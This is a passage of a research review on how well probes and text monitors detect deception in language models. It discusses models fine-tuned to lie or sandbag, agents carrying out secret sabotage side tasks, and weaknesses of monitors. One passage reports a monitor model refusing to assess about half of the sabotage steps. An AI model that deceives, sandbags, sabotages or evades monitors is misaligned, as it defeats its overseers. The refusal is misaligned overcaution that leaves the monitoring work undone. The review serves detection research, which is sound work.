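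Giving the lie and the honest answer the same prompt removes one confound but reverses two others. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438. But a model playing a flat-earther is more likely to give the false answer, and that answer also obeys the prompt. A probe that responds to unlikely text or disobedience will therefore rank true answers as lies.

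To find out which confounds mattered, they built a separate test for each. The square-brackets test described earlier covers obedience. For likelihood, they showed the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, which made the next wrong answer more likely. For belief, they described characters with false beliefs, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without telling the model to express those beliefs. On Llama, the follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues scored at least 0.99 on the likelihood and belief tests but 0.141 on the obedience test. On Gemma 4, it was near perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 after the shared character prompt, so some other confound must be involved.

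von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples where the prompt demands a false answer and the reply either gives it or tells the truth. This probe scored 0.976 after the shared character prompt on Llama, and at least 0.900 with and without the shared prompt on all three models they tested. Its perfect scores on the three confound tests are less informative, because they had designed the training data to remove those confounds.

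### Two labels that agree on every training example

A probe can also measure the wrong thing because its training data gives no way to tell two labels apart. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu studied this with a game. The prompt tells a model the value of a flag, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't rely on the letter alone.

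| | Ally, flag is 1 | Ally, flag is 0 | Rival, flag is 1 | Rival, flag is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer the game requires | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect the true value using only ally trials, where the model is expected to be honest. The two rows are identical there, so training a probe for the required answer would produce exactly the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so every pair that the probe ranks correctly for one label is wrong for the other:

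$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1.$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied on every rival trial in the test. Across three training runs, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the truth from the same test activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

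The second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may only be recovering a copy of that value. Still, the result shows that a score far below 0.5 doesn't mean the truth has disappeared from the activations.

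Good performance on honest examples doesn't show what a probe measures either. Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on ally trials under one version of the prompt. One had been retrained for that version, and the other came from a different version. On the same rival trials, the retrained probe had an AUROC for the truth of 0.080, and the other had an AUROC of 0.986. A researcher who retrains a probe for each prompt or model could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

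### Models trained to lie

Researchers can train a model to lie so that the prompt doesn't have to instruct it to. Cooney and colleagues did this with Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, producing 13 lying models of seven types. One type assumes that the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. Another underperforms on maths questions in English and denies doing so.

For each type, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model made small edits to these responses. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the original model on the questions and edited responses.

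A model trained to deny something may have learned only the denial, so Cooney and colleagues checked for the underlying belief in two ways. They kept only the responses whose written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks with no question about it, such as translating a sentence into French where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.6 gender models used the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of these tasks, and the Qwen 3.5 ones did so in 60%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of the earlier trained liars they surveyed.

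The honest answers came from the same models, in reply to similar questions about things they had no reason to hide. For example, a gender model was asked whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The table gives median scores for these tests and for prompted lies on the corresponding models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
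| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The language-model judge scored much higher, at 0.82, but it could read the same reasoning that the researchers had used to verify the beliefs.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the three declines in the table, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the gender-secret system prompts without any fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe and the token-probability detector were still near chance in balanced accuracy, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning did cause its decline.

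### The same denial from two models

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported far better results in *Telling FIBS*, using seven of the same models trained to lie and one of their own. Their main probe for these tests is a small transformer that combines information from many tokens and layers. The two studies also differ in several other ways.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
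| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B | Versions of Qwen 3.6 27B only |
| Probe's training data | The model's own honest and deceptive answers about cities | 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, mostly from other sources |
| What the probe uses | One layer, at the answer to "did you lie?" | Six layers, over the whole final exchange |
| Honest answers | Control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | True denials of the other models' hidden goals |

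On the seven shared types, the median AUROC was 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe and 0.94 for the transformer probe. Only part of this gap comes from the larger probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The best linear probe closes more than half the gap, although the researchers chose its layer using the test results. On the maths type, the transformer probe did slightly worse than the "did you lie?" probe (0.70 against about 0.74).

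The 0.94 also comes from a test in which the model's reasoning, including signs of the hidden goal, was still in the text. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning and appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the median over all eight models was 0.91. The gender models' scores fell from an average of 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.83, so the written reasoning may have raised the earlier scores.

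Their most striking result is an AUROC of 0.995 on the test described earlier, in which two models deny the same hidden goal and only one is lying. The transcripts match in topic and form but come from different models. This is a less direct problem than in the sandbagging test of Lin and colleagues, because the probe was trained on labels that marked falsehoods and couldn't have learned from them which of these two models lies. Still, fine-tuning could change a model's activations and raise its probe scores for reasons unrelated to lying. Having both models deny a goal that neither has would test for this.

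The 0.995 isn't typical of trained liars either. It comes from the lying model that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves, on which their probe did best. When each model's lies were compared with its own honest denials, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to almost 1 across all eight models.

Their own model also allows a better-controlled test. A line in its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise or a free customer. For enterprise customers, it steers questions about GPUs towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. For free customers, it behaves normally. On new GPU questions, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free ones. The truth of a denial depends on both the customer and the question:

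| The model denies | Enterprise customer | Free customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promoting Bird Labs | Lie | Honest |
| Having another model's goal | Honest | Honest |

A probe that detected only the word "enterprise" couldn't separate the two kinds of denial within the enterprise column, and one that detected only questions about Bird Labs would do equally well in both columns. The transformer probe had an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free ones. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it flagged 94% of the Bird Labs denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers.

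Neither the customer line nor the question alone can explain the result. Judging by the 0.745, denials about Bird Labs seem to score somewhat higher even when they are honest, perhaps because of the topic or because the hidden goal still has some influence for free customers. The result is the strongest evidence here that a probe can respond to what a model believes about itself, though it comes from a single model with one artificial goal.

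Two other tests in the study are less well controlled. On politically sensitive questions, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. But the honest answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so identifying the question might be enough to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. In the other test, a hint pushed a model to change an answer it otherwise gave consistently. Hollinsworth and colleagues paired honest and deceptive answers to the same question, and the probe was near perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. However, only the deceptive answers follow the hint, so anyone who can see the hint could probably tell them apart.

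### The original model as a control

The two models in the 0.995 comparison each wrote their own denials. In the control described earlier, Al Zami and colleagues kept the text identical by running the original model on a fine-tuned liar's transcripts. Their knowledge direction scored 0.861 on the Gender-Secret liar's activations and 0.629 on the original Llama's.

The difference in scores seems to come from the models' activations rather than from the separate direction built inside each model, because a direction built in the original model scored 0.865 on the liar's activations. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed the activations in a way that helps separate the lies from the honest answers.

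This doesn't show that the change is a belief about the user's gender. The lies and honest answers differ in topic, and a model fine-tuned on questions about gender may process that topic differently for other reasons. The knowledge direction also scored only 0.037 above the upper edge of the band for random directions on the liar's activations, which was 0.824. When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction without the wording of the knowledge-denial benchmark, it scored 0.747, well inside the band. A stricter test would fine-tune a second model on the same topic without giving it anything to hide, and compare it with the liar on the same transcripts.

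### Whether the labelled lies are lies

Matching the honest answers doesn't help if the answers labelled as lies aren't lies. Smith and colleagues doubt existing labels of strategic deception because similar behaviour can have other causes:

- Reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a response to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything.
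- Role-play. A model told to be a deceptive character may be taking part in a fiction with no intention of misleading anyone.
- Changed belief. A prompt can seem to alter what the model believes, in which case a statement that contradicts its usual view may be honest.

Researchers have to see how a model's behaviour changes across closely related situations to tell strategic deception from a reflex. A model that is trying to create a false belief should respond to changes in what the other person knows, while a reflex may not. Smith and colleagues warn that mixing the two in a test set can make a good detector look bad, because it might catch all the strategic deception and rightly ignore the reflexes.

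Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose a share $e$ of the answers labelled as lies are really honest, and the detector gives them the same scores as the other honest answers. Its AUROC and its balanced accuracy at the best threshold would both be $1 - e/2$, which is 0.90 if 20% of the lies are mislabelled. For label errors alone to explain the "did you lie?" probe's score of 0.65, 70% of the lies would have to be mislabelled, which seems unlikely given Cooney and colleagues' checks.

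One reply to Smith and colleagues is to stop trying to label intent and test only for knowing falsehoods, which is how most of this work defines a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this approach and accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation clearly states the fact, for example in the result of a tool the model used.
- The model states the fact once the researchers remove the pressure to deny it.
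- The model did well in training that required it to learn the fact.

This definition no longer depends on whether the model wants to mislead anyone, so role-play isn't a problem as long as the model still believes the truth while playing the role. However, the definition excludes statements that are true but misleading. It also doesn't settle whether a prompt has changed the model's belief. Removing the pressure shows what the model believes without it, but the pressure may have persuaded the model. Smith and colleagues consider this approach valuable but not sufficient on its own.

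Cooney and colleagues point out that checking beliefs also introduces a bias. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a kind of lie detection, so a verified test set contains only lies that some method can already detect. In their case, the beliefs had to appear in the model's reasoning. The test would leave out a model that never revealed its belief anywhere, and that kind of model may matter most for safety.

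With the maths liar, it is hard to tell a bad label from a bad detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on it, and they suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone just asks. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they added an example of the model underperforming earlier in the conversation. But this put a deliberately poor maths answer before each lie and not before the honest denials, so the probe could be detecting that answer rather than the lie. They had also kept only denials where a monitor found the hidden goal in the model's reasoning, which often included statements such as "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". A model that writes this probably knows about its goal, so the 0.63 may well be a failure of the probe.

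## Comparing the probe with cheaper or simpler detectors

A probe that beats random directions, text classifiers and shuffled labels may still not be worth running if an easier method catches the same lies. Without using activations, a researcher can ask the model whether it lied, read the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, or have another language model judge the transcript.

### Asking the model whether it lied

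A model that has lied will often deny it, but its token probabilities can still help detect the lie. Suppose we ask a model "Did you respond truthfully?" in two conversations. It answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.9 both times, but gives "No" a probability of 0.02 in the first and 0.001 in the second. The score $\ln p(\text{No}) - \ln p(\text{Yes})$ is -3.8 for the first and -6.8 for the second, so the first ranks as more likely to contain a lie.

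Hollinsworth and colleagues used this score as a baseline for their probes. On the eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their transformer probe, so good results on these models are no reason to prefer the probe. On the test with hints, the token probabilities matched the probe on the larger Qwen models, but the probe did better on three other models.

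A detector trained on activations can do worse than one trained on token probabilities. Cooney and colleagues' unrelated-questions detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 on prompted lies when they trained it on token probabilities, and 0.76 when they trained it on activations.

### Adding probe scores to a text monitor

Two detectors with the same AUROC may catch different lies, so comparing a probe with a text-only monitor doesn't show how much the probe would add to that monitor. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) proposes measuring this directly by comparing a monitor that reads only the text with one that also gets the probe's score for each token. The black-to-white boost is the second monitor's performance minus the first's. If the text-only monitor scores 0.90 and adding the probe raises this to 0.92,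 the boost is 0.02, however well the probe does alone.

Parrack and colleagues described the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging". A boost can be negative if the language model gives too much weight to a misleading score.

An argument in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows when a boost should be possible. Let $Y$ be whether an answer is a lie, $T$ the transcript and $S$ the probe's scores. The information that the scores add to the transcript can't exceed the uncertainty that the transcript leaves:

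$$I(Y; S \mid T) \le H(Y \mid T).$$

If the transcript is enough to determine the answer, the right-hand side is zero and an ideal reader gains nothing from the activations. Activations can help when the answer depends on the model's weights, for example on a goal it learned in fine-tuning, and the monitor doesn't know those weights. They can also help a real monitor that overlooks evidence in the text, so a positive boost doesn't prove that the text was uninformative.

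The paper also reruns each monitor with evidence from a different conversation, to measure how well the monitor does without relevant evidence. A similar control, giving a text monitor another transcript's probe scores, would show whether the boost came from the scores or from the change in the prompt.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies that four models in Liars' Bench told when instructed to, adding information in stages to measure the value of activations. The first version used token counts from the question and reply, the next added a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and later versions added activations one layer at a time, starting near the output. The first layer of activations raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less.

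More labelled data didn't fully make up for missing activations. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and activations from one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and activations from one layer.

A probe would probably add less than the 0.13 to a good judge. The lies were wrong answers about whether a statement was true, so a judge that knew the facts could recognise many of them from the text, which a detector using only token counts could not do.

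The gain also depended on the type of lie. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the type used in training but 0.67 on new types. For one new type, in which models chose a different answer under pressure, AUROC was highest with the text and log-probabilities alone and fell when Goyal and colleagues added activations. They suggest that the activations let the detector fit details specific to the training lies.

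### Prompted and fine-tuned text detectors

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, found a similar failure to transfer in detectors that use only text. Its dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model plays chess after it was warned that it will be deleted if its rating is too high. In another, a model chooses a wrong answer because a star marks it, then gives a different reason for its choice. In others, a model plays a public relations role, agrees with a mistaken user or denies having an ability.

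A model's answer under pressure was a candidate lie if it contradicted the answer the model had given earlier, when asked the same question neutrally. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates using information about how each example was made, and about 25% of the labels changed.

They then tried four prompts for detecting the lies. In two, they asked the model "Did you lie?", with or without a detailed definition of lying. In the other two, they asked it to assess a transcript as an outside observer, again with or without detailed instructions. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance.

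The observer prompts worked better, and Hopkins and colleagues suggest this is because a model playing a role avoids breaking character. But the simplest self-report prompt asked for a single letter, while the observer prompts let the model explain itself and give a score from 1 to 100. These differences could account for some of the improvement.

Gemma had room to improve, so they fine-tuned Gemma models to answer the question. They trained each detector on half the types of lie, with about 5,000 examples per group, and tested it on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely above prompting. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more types of lie in training didn't help. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. For example, one trained on false claims of being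 unable to produce ASCII art did well on the chess games.

The scores of 0.98 to 0.99 aren't directly comparable with the fine-tuned results, because they appear to come from Qwen's own lies rather than Gemma's. They may also partly reflect agreement with GPT-5's labelling mistakes. By the formula in the previous section, even a perfect detector can't reach 0.98 if more than 4% of the responses labelled as lies are actually honest. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the category, though each category had at most ten examples. If the labels are that noisy, a detector must share some of GPT-5's mistakes to score 0.98, and another language model reading the same text is more likely to share them than a probe is.

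Hopkins and colleagues didn't test activation probes, so their study doesn't show whether probes outperform prompting. It still provides a demanding baseline for probes, because a user with access to a capable model can get a text detector by prompting it, without collecting labelled lies.

### Probes one point ahead on sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. They report these AUROCs for Qwen3.5-397B, their main example:

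| Test | Best probe | Strongest text monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

They describe the text monitors as orders of magnitude more expensive to run. The monitors read the user's request and the agent's messages, tool calls and results, but not its reasoning or its system prompt.

The secret instructions were in the system prompt, which was apparently still in the agent's context when the researchers recorded the activations. That could help the probe, but it can't explain the whole score. On SHADE-Arena, the steps that counted as innocent included 11,021 from honest runs and 5,875 from sabotage runs before the sabotage began. A detector that recognised only the instructions would give the second group the same score as the sabotage steps, for an AUROC of (11,021 + 5,875/2)/16,896 = 0.83.

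The intervals around these scores probably overlap. A rough calculation that treats each run as one observation gives 95% intervals of about ±0.01 on SHADE-Arena and ±0.005 on BashArena, about as large as the differences between the detectors. The detectors could still differ even if the intervals overlap, and a paired interval would be the right test of that.

The probe's advantage is clearer at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the same BashArena steps, the probe caught 73% of the sabotage steps and the text monitor caught 35%.

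### Making the comparison fair

To find out whether activations add anything, researchers should give the detectors the same text. Cooney and colleagues' judge had an advantage because it had access to the models' reasoning, while the probe had the advantage in the sabotage tests. Someone choosing a monitor for deployment should instead give each detector everything it would have in use, including the reasoning if available.

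Giving labelled examples to only one detector can also bias the comparison. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 examples from the intended setting improved their probes for detecting high-stakes conversations, and with more examples the probes overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The prompted model had none of these examples, so a fairer test would include some in its prompt or fine-tune it on them.

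Researchers should search equally hard for a good prompt for both methods. Gemma's range of 0.46 to 0.80 shows how weak a poorly chosen text baseline can be. Probes that read a follow-up question also depend on which question is chosen. On BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more specific question than on SHADE-Arena, which raised their probes' AUROC on Qwen by 0.03 to 0.06. The probe's lead over the text monitor was only 0.004. They kept the monitors' prompts the same in both settings, so choosing a prompt for each setting might have closed the gap. Researchers should choose prompts and questions on validation data.

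The threshold rule can reverse a ranking. Cooney and colleagues set the judge's cutoff by hand but set the other detectors' thresholds at 1% of ordinary chat answers, so their balanced accuracies reflect different false-alarm rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same rule for every detector, but the choice of rate still mattered. These are the shares of sabotage steps caught on SHADE-Arena when the agent was Nemotron-3 Ultra:

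| Detector | At most 1% false alarms | At most 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best probe at each rate | 45.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 84.8% |

The two text monitors score zero in the first column because more than 1% of innocent steps received the maximum score. The researchers also assigned that score when a monitor refused to answer or its provider blocked the request. No threshold could separate steps that all had the maximum score. Probes rarely have this problem because their scores are continuous. Asking the monitors for finer scores, or combining their scores with token probabilities, might fix part of the problem.

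How refusals are scored matters even more for Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to assess about half of Qwen's sabotage steps and 5% of its innocent ones. Counting a refusal as "not suspicious" put its AUROC at or below chance. A comparison should therefore state how often each monitor refused and how the researchers scored refusals.

### When a tie is enough

A probe that performs only as well as a judge can still be worth using because it needs much less computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes needed about a millionth of the computation of medium-sized language-model monitors with similar AUROCs. The probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so its score is available almost immediately, which makes it practical to check every answer.

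The probe saves less computation if it only decides which cases a language-model judge should read. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using their probes as a first filter at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more cases than at 1%. If the cases of interest are rare, the judge would still read 20% to 40% of the traffic, so its workload would fall by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Their other scheme, which sends the judge only the cases the probe classifies with the least confidence, also beat either method alone for a given amount of computation.

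Another argument for probes is that some lies can't be detected from the text alone. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that text monitors can't access knowledge that a model holds but doesn't express. Text monitors also need a trusted model capable enough to supervise the one being tested. Hollinsworth, also at FAR.AI, and colleagues expect future models' written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring, which would weaken judges that depend on it.

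But existing probes often depend on the text too. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing evidence such as system prompts and written reasoning lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points. A tie on ordinary transcripts is therefore little reason to expect the probe to work when the text is uninformative. Researchers have to test it on such cases, for example with identical denials from models that do and don't have the hidden goal.

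A probe can match another detector's AUROC and still catch fewer cases at the threshold someone would use. At a 1% false-alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. A language model judge can also explain its decision to a reviewer, and it works on models whose activations the user can't access.

Saving compute is a weaker reason to prefer a probe over token probabilities than over a judge. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues read activations after a follow-up question, so the model has to process that question anyway. Reading its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" at the same point takes almost no extra compute and needs no labelled lies. If the two methods perform equally well, token probabilities are the simpler choice.

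## Reporting standards researchers have proposed

As of late 2026, there doesn't seem to be an agreed standard for reporting how well a deception probe works, and no conference or standards body seems to require the comparisons in the previous sections. In a November 2026 survey of interpretability research, Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as "still evolving".

The closest thing to a common test is Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection competition, which ranks detectors by their average AUROC over ten held-out datasets. This makes scores comparable but doesn't show whether a detector beats a text classifier or a random direction. The competition also covers only part of the problem. According to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, current benchmarks work best when a model makes a concrete claim that researchers can compare with an established belief. An agent that misleads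 by leaving things out during a long task is harder to label.

### What each proposal asks for

Several groups have proposed their own rules, mostly for the kind of probe they study.

| Proposal | Kind of probe | What to report | Main extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noël | Zero-shot directions | Every prompt's score, a meaningless direction's score, all pipeline choices | About six GPU-hours for ten small models |
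| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Any interpretability method | The exact question, the uncertainty, a test against explicit null models | Often one forward pass or less per null model |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Zero-shot directions | Random bands, same-wording tests, paired intervals, catch rate at a fixed threshold | Thousands of role-play answers for the random personas |
| Barez and colleagues | Trained probes | Control tasks, results for all layers, stability across seeds and data splits, causal tests | Retraining, and experiments that change activations |
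| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Trained probes | Margin over the strongest text classifier | A few small classifiers |
| *The Truth Was Never Gone* | Probes trained to read the truth | A fixed probe's scores beside retrained ones, and how often the model lied for each true answer | Labelled deceptive examples |

Noël wants every prompt's score because the choice of prompt has such a large effect on which model scores higher, and an average would hide this. Noël also gives a formula for how many prompts a study needs to rank models reliably. With $k$ prompts and $n$ blocks of test items, the reliability is

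$$\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \sigma^2_{mw}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{res}/(kn)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance that comes from real differences between models. The terms $\sigma^2_{mw}$ and $\sigma^2_{mi}$ measure how much the models' relative scores change with the prompt and with the test items, and $\sigma^2_{res}$ is the remaining variance. Reaching a reliability of 0.80, a conventional target, takes about nine prompts, whereas current practice is to use one. The estimate of nine assumes that models really differ as much as published scores suggest. Noël measured the differences for one family of models, OLMo-2, and found that it takes ten prompts. Researchers who test a single model don't need this formula, but they should still report every prompt they tried, because Natarajan and colleagues found that prompts also explain most of the variation in trained deception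 probes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare what they are trying to explain, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. For a lie detector, the declaration might be "we test whether a linear probe at the middle layer can rank lies above honest answers on these five datasets, measured by AUROC". If several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report all of them. They don't have to use the paper's mathematical framework, but they must report null models, uncertainty and the scope of the claim. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

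The paper also argues that these tests can need little compute, since 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This holds only if none of the 20 matches the real result, which gives $1/21 = 0.048$. Twenty draws are also too few to estimate the cutoff for the top 2.5% of random scores. There is no reason to stop at 20 for random directions, because each one needs only dot products with saved activations. Using so few draws makes more sense when each one requires running or retraining a model.

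The random personas of Al Zami and colleagues take more computation. Their method uses 35 roles, five versions of each role's instructions and 30 questions, so a random set built the same way requires 5,250 generated and judged answers per model. They recommend repeating the tests on every new model. They would accept a model trained to lie as a test only if the lies can't already be separated using the original model's activations on the same transcripts.

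*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring both a single fixed probe across all conditions and a probe retrained for each condition, to separate changes in the model from changes in the probe. In one experiment, 14 versions of a prompt gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with retrained probes, but from 0.875 to 1.000 with a fixed one. But on a different task, fixed probes fell as low as 0.282 while retrained ones reached 1.000.

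The paper advises splitting the lying rate by the true answer because two models each gave a rival the same answer whatever the truth was. Those answers were false about half the time, so the models seemed to be lying about half the time. A single lying rate would have hidden that their answers never changed.

### Agreements and conflicts

All six proposals reject the idea that a high score is enough on its own. They differ mainly over what to compare it with.

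Noël's main null is a direction with scrambled labels, and the secondary null is random directions. Random directions set a higher bar in Noël's data, so it is easier to conclude that a published score fails against them. The lower bar is therefore the cautious choice for a critic, while researchers who claim that their own probe works should use the higher one. Al Zami and colleagues use random directions for most of their tests and add random personas to check whether their choice of roles matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not rank null models, because each one tests something different. That seems right, but when several nulls fit the way a probe was built, a claim of success should survive the hardest of them.

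Whether 0.5 is a fair reference depends on the metric and the claim. Noël correctly rejects it for scores that take the largest distance from 0.5 over all layers, since even a meaningless direction gets a positive distance. Cooney and colleagues draw their chance lines at 0.5 for ordinary AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is also correct. If researchers fix the direction, its sign and the layer in advance, 0.5 is a fair reference for the narrow claim that the scores are related to the labels, but it is too low for any claim about why they are related.

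Some of the rules suit only one kind of probe. Comparison with random directions is a serious test for a zero-shot direction, but a probe trained on similar answers almost always beats them. Control tasks suit trained probes, because a zero-shot direction has no labels from the test data to memorise. A trained text classifier is a fair baseline only for a probe trained on the same labels. Fixed thresholds, paired intervals and same-wording tests work for any detector.

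Barez and colleagues ask for causal tests, which change the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Whether these tests are needed depends on the claim rather than the probe. A researcher who says that the model uses this direction to lie needs them. Barez and colleagues say that a safety filter only has to detect information, so a researcher who just reports a catch rate can skip them. They also list evaluating a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing.

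### Publishing thresholds and individual scores

A catch rate is hard to check unless researchers publish the threshold, the answers they used to set it and the code. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues put their code and their probe's outputs online with *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney and colleagues could therefore trace the 96% catch rate to the way the code set the threshold, instead of having only a failed replication to report.

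Researchers can go further and publish one row per answer, with the score, label, question and prompt. Readers could then compute a catch rate at any threshold, resample by question or test a subset with identical wording. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a paper on probes that flag harmful text, used a separately written program to recompute every reported result from saved predictions. The program had its own code for score signs, ties, data splits and bootstrap intervals, so a mistake in the original code for any of these would probably have caused a mismatch.

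Readers need the activations to test random directions, because individual scores aren't enough. *Excess Separability* (2026), which describes a plan to use probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark in training, proposes releasing the activations, the probe weights and every score from the shuffled-label tests. A reader who has only a p-value can't check what a different test statistic would have shown.

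Readers can still misinterpret released files that lack documentation. Noël reanalysed data from two studies of evaluation awareness and found that two score files had their layers and test items swapped relative to the others. The sign of the published relationship with model size depended on which arrangement the researchers had intended.

Readers also need the number of lies and honest answers behind each score. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how models' confidence relates to deception, reports an AUROC only if both classes have at least ten responses. It also lists which responses it left out, such as those with no usable label. Ten is a low minimum because, by the standard-error formula given earlier, a useless detector tested on ten lies and ten honest answers can score as high as 0.76 without the result being unusual.

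### Preregistration

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistration, which means writing down the tests, and preferably what will count as success, before seeing the results. It cites the example of psychology and the social sciences, which adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate.

The competition entry of Al Zami and colleagues shows why fixing a protocol in advance matters. Before looking at the test data, they fixed theirs, including a rule to drop the model's written reasoning. On the eight datasets they could use, their combined persona and knowledge detector averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30. Keeping the reasoning, which the protocol listed as a secondary test, raised the average to 0.758 and the rank to 7th. With the same change, the persona direction alone rose from 11th to 3rd. Without a protocol, they could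 have reported 3rd place and plausibly justified keeping the reasoning.

They also preregistered a test of whether more varied role-play questions would improve the persona direction. Adding 30 questions of the original kind gave an average AUROC of 0.904, while adding 30 varied ones typically gave 0.890. They published this result even though it went against the idea that variety would help. Noël wrote down two predictions before reading the relevant data and reports that one failed.

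*Excess Separability* also states in advance what each outcome will mean. If its probe can detect benchmark text that a model saw only a few times, the probe counts as a usable auditing tool. If detection takes many more exposures, the paper will report that limit as its finding. If the signal doesn't depend reliably on exposure, only the study of confounds will count as a contribution.

A protocol can't make a dataset an independent test if the dataset has already shaped the method. Al Zami and colleagues designed ten of their roles after an earlier direction failed on the knowledge-denial dataset, and they say this dataset served as development data. A plan can also turn out to be bad. Theirs used a random split that proved uninformative, so they replaced it with a balanced one. They disclosed that change and two departures from the competition protocol, so readers can decide how much weight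 to give the results.

### How five papers from 2026 compare

These papers are examples rather than a representative sample, but each one leaves out something that a reader would need.

| Paper | What it reports | What a reader still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Class counts, random bands, same-wording tests, paired intervals, fixed thresholds, failed tests | The code and the preregistration documents, which are available only on request |
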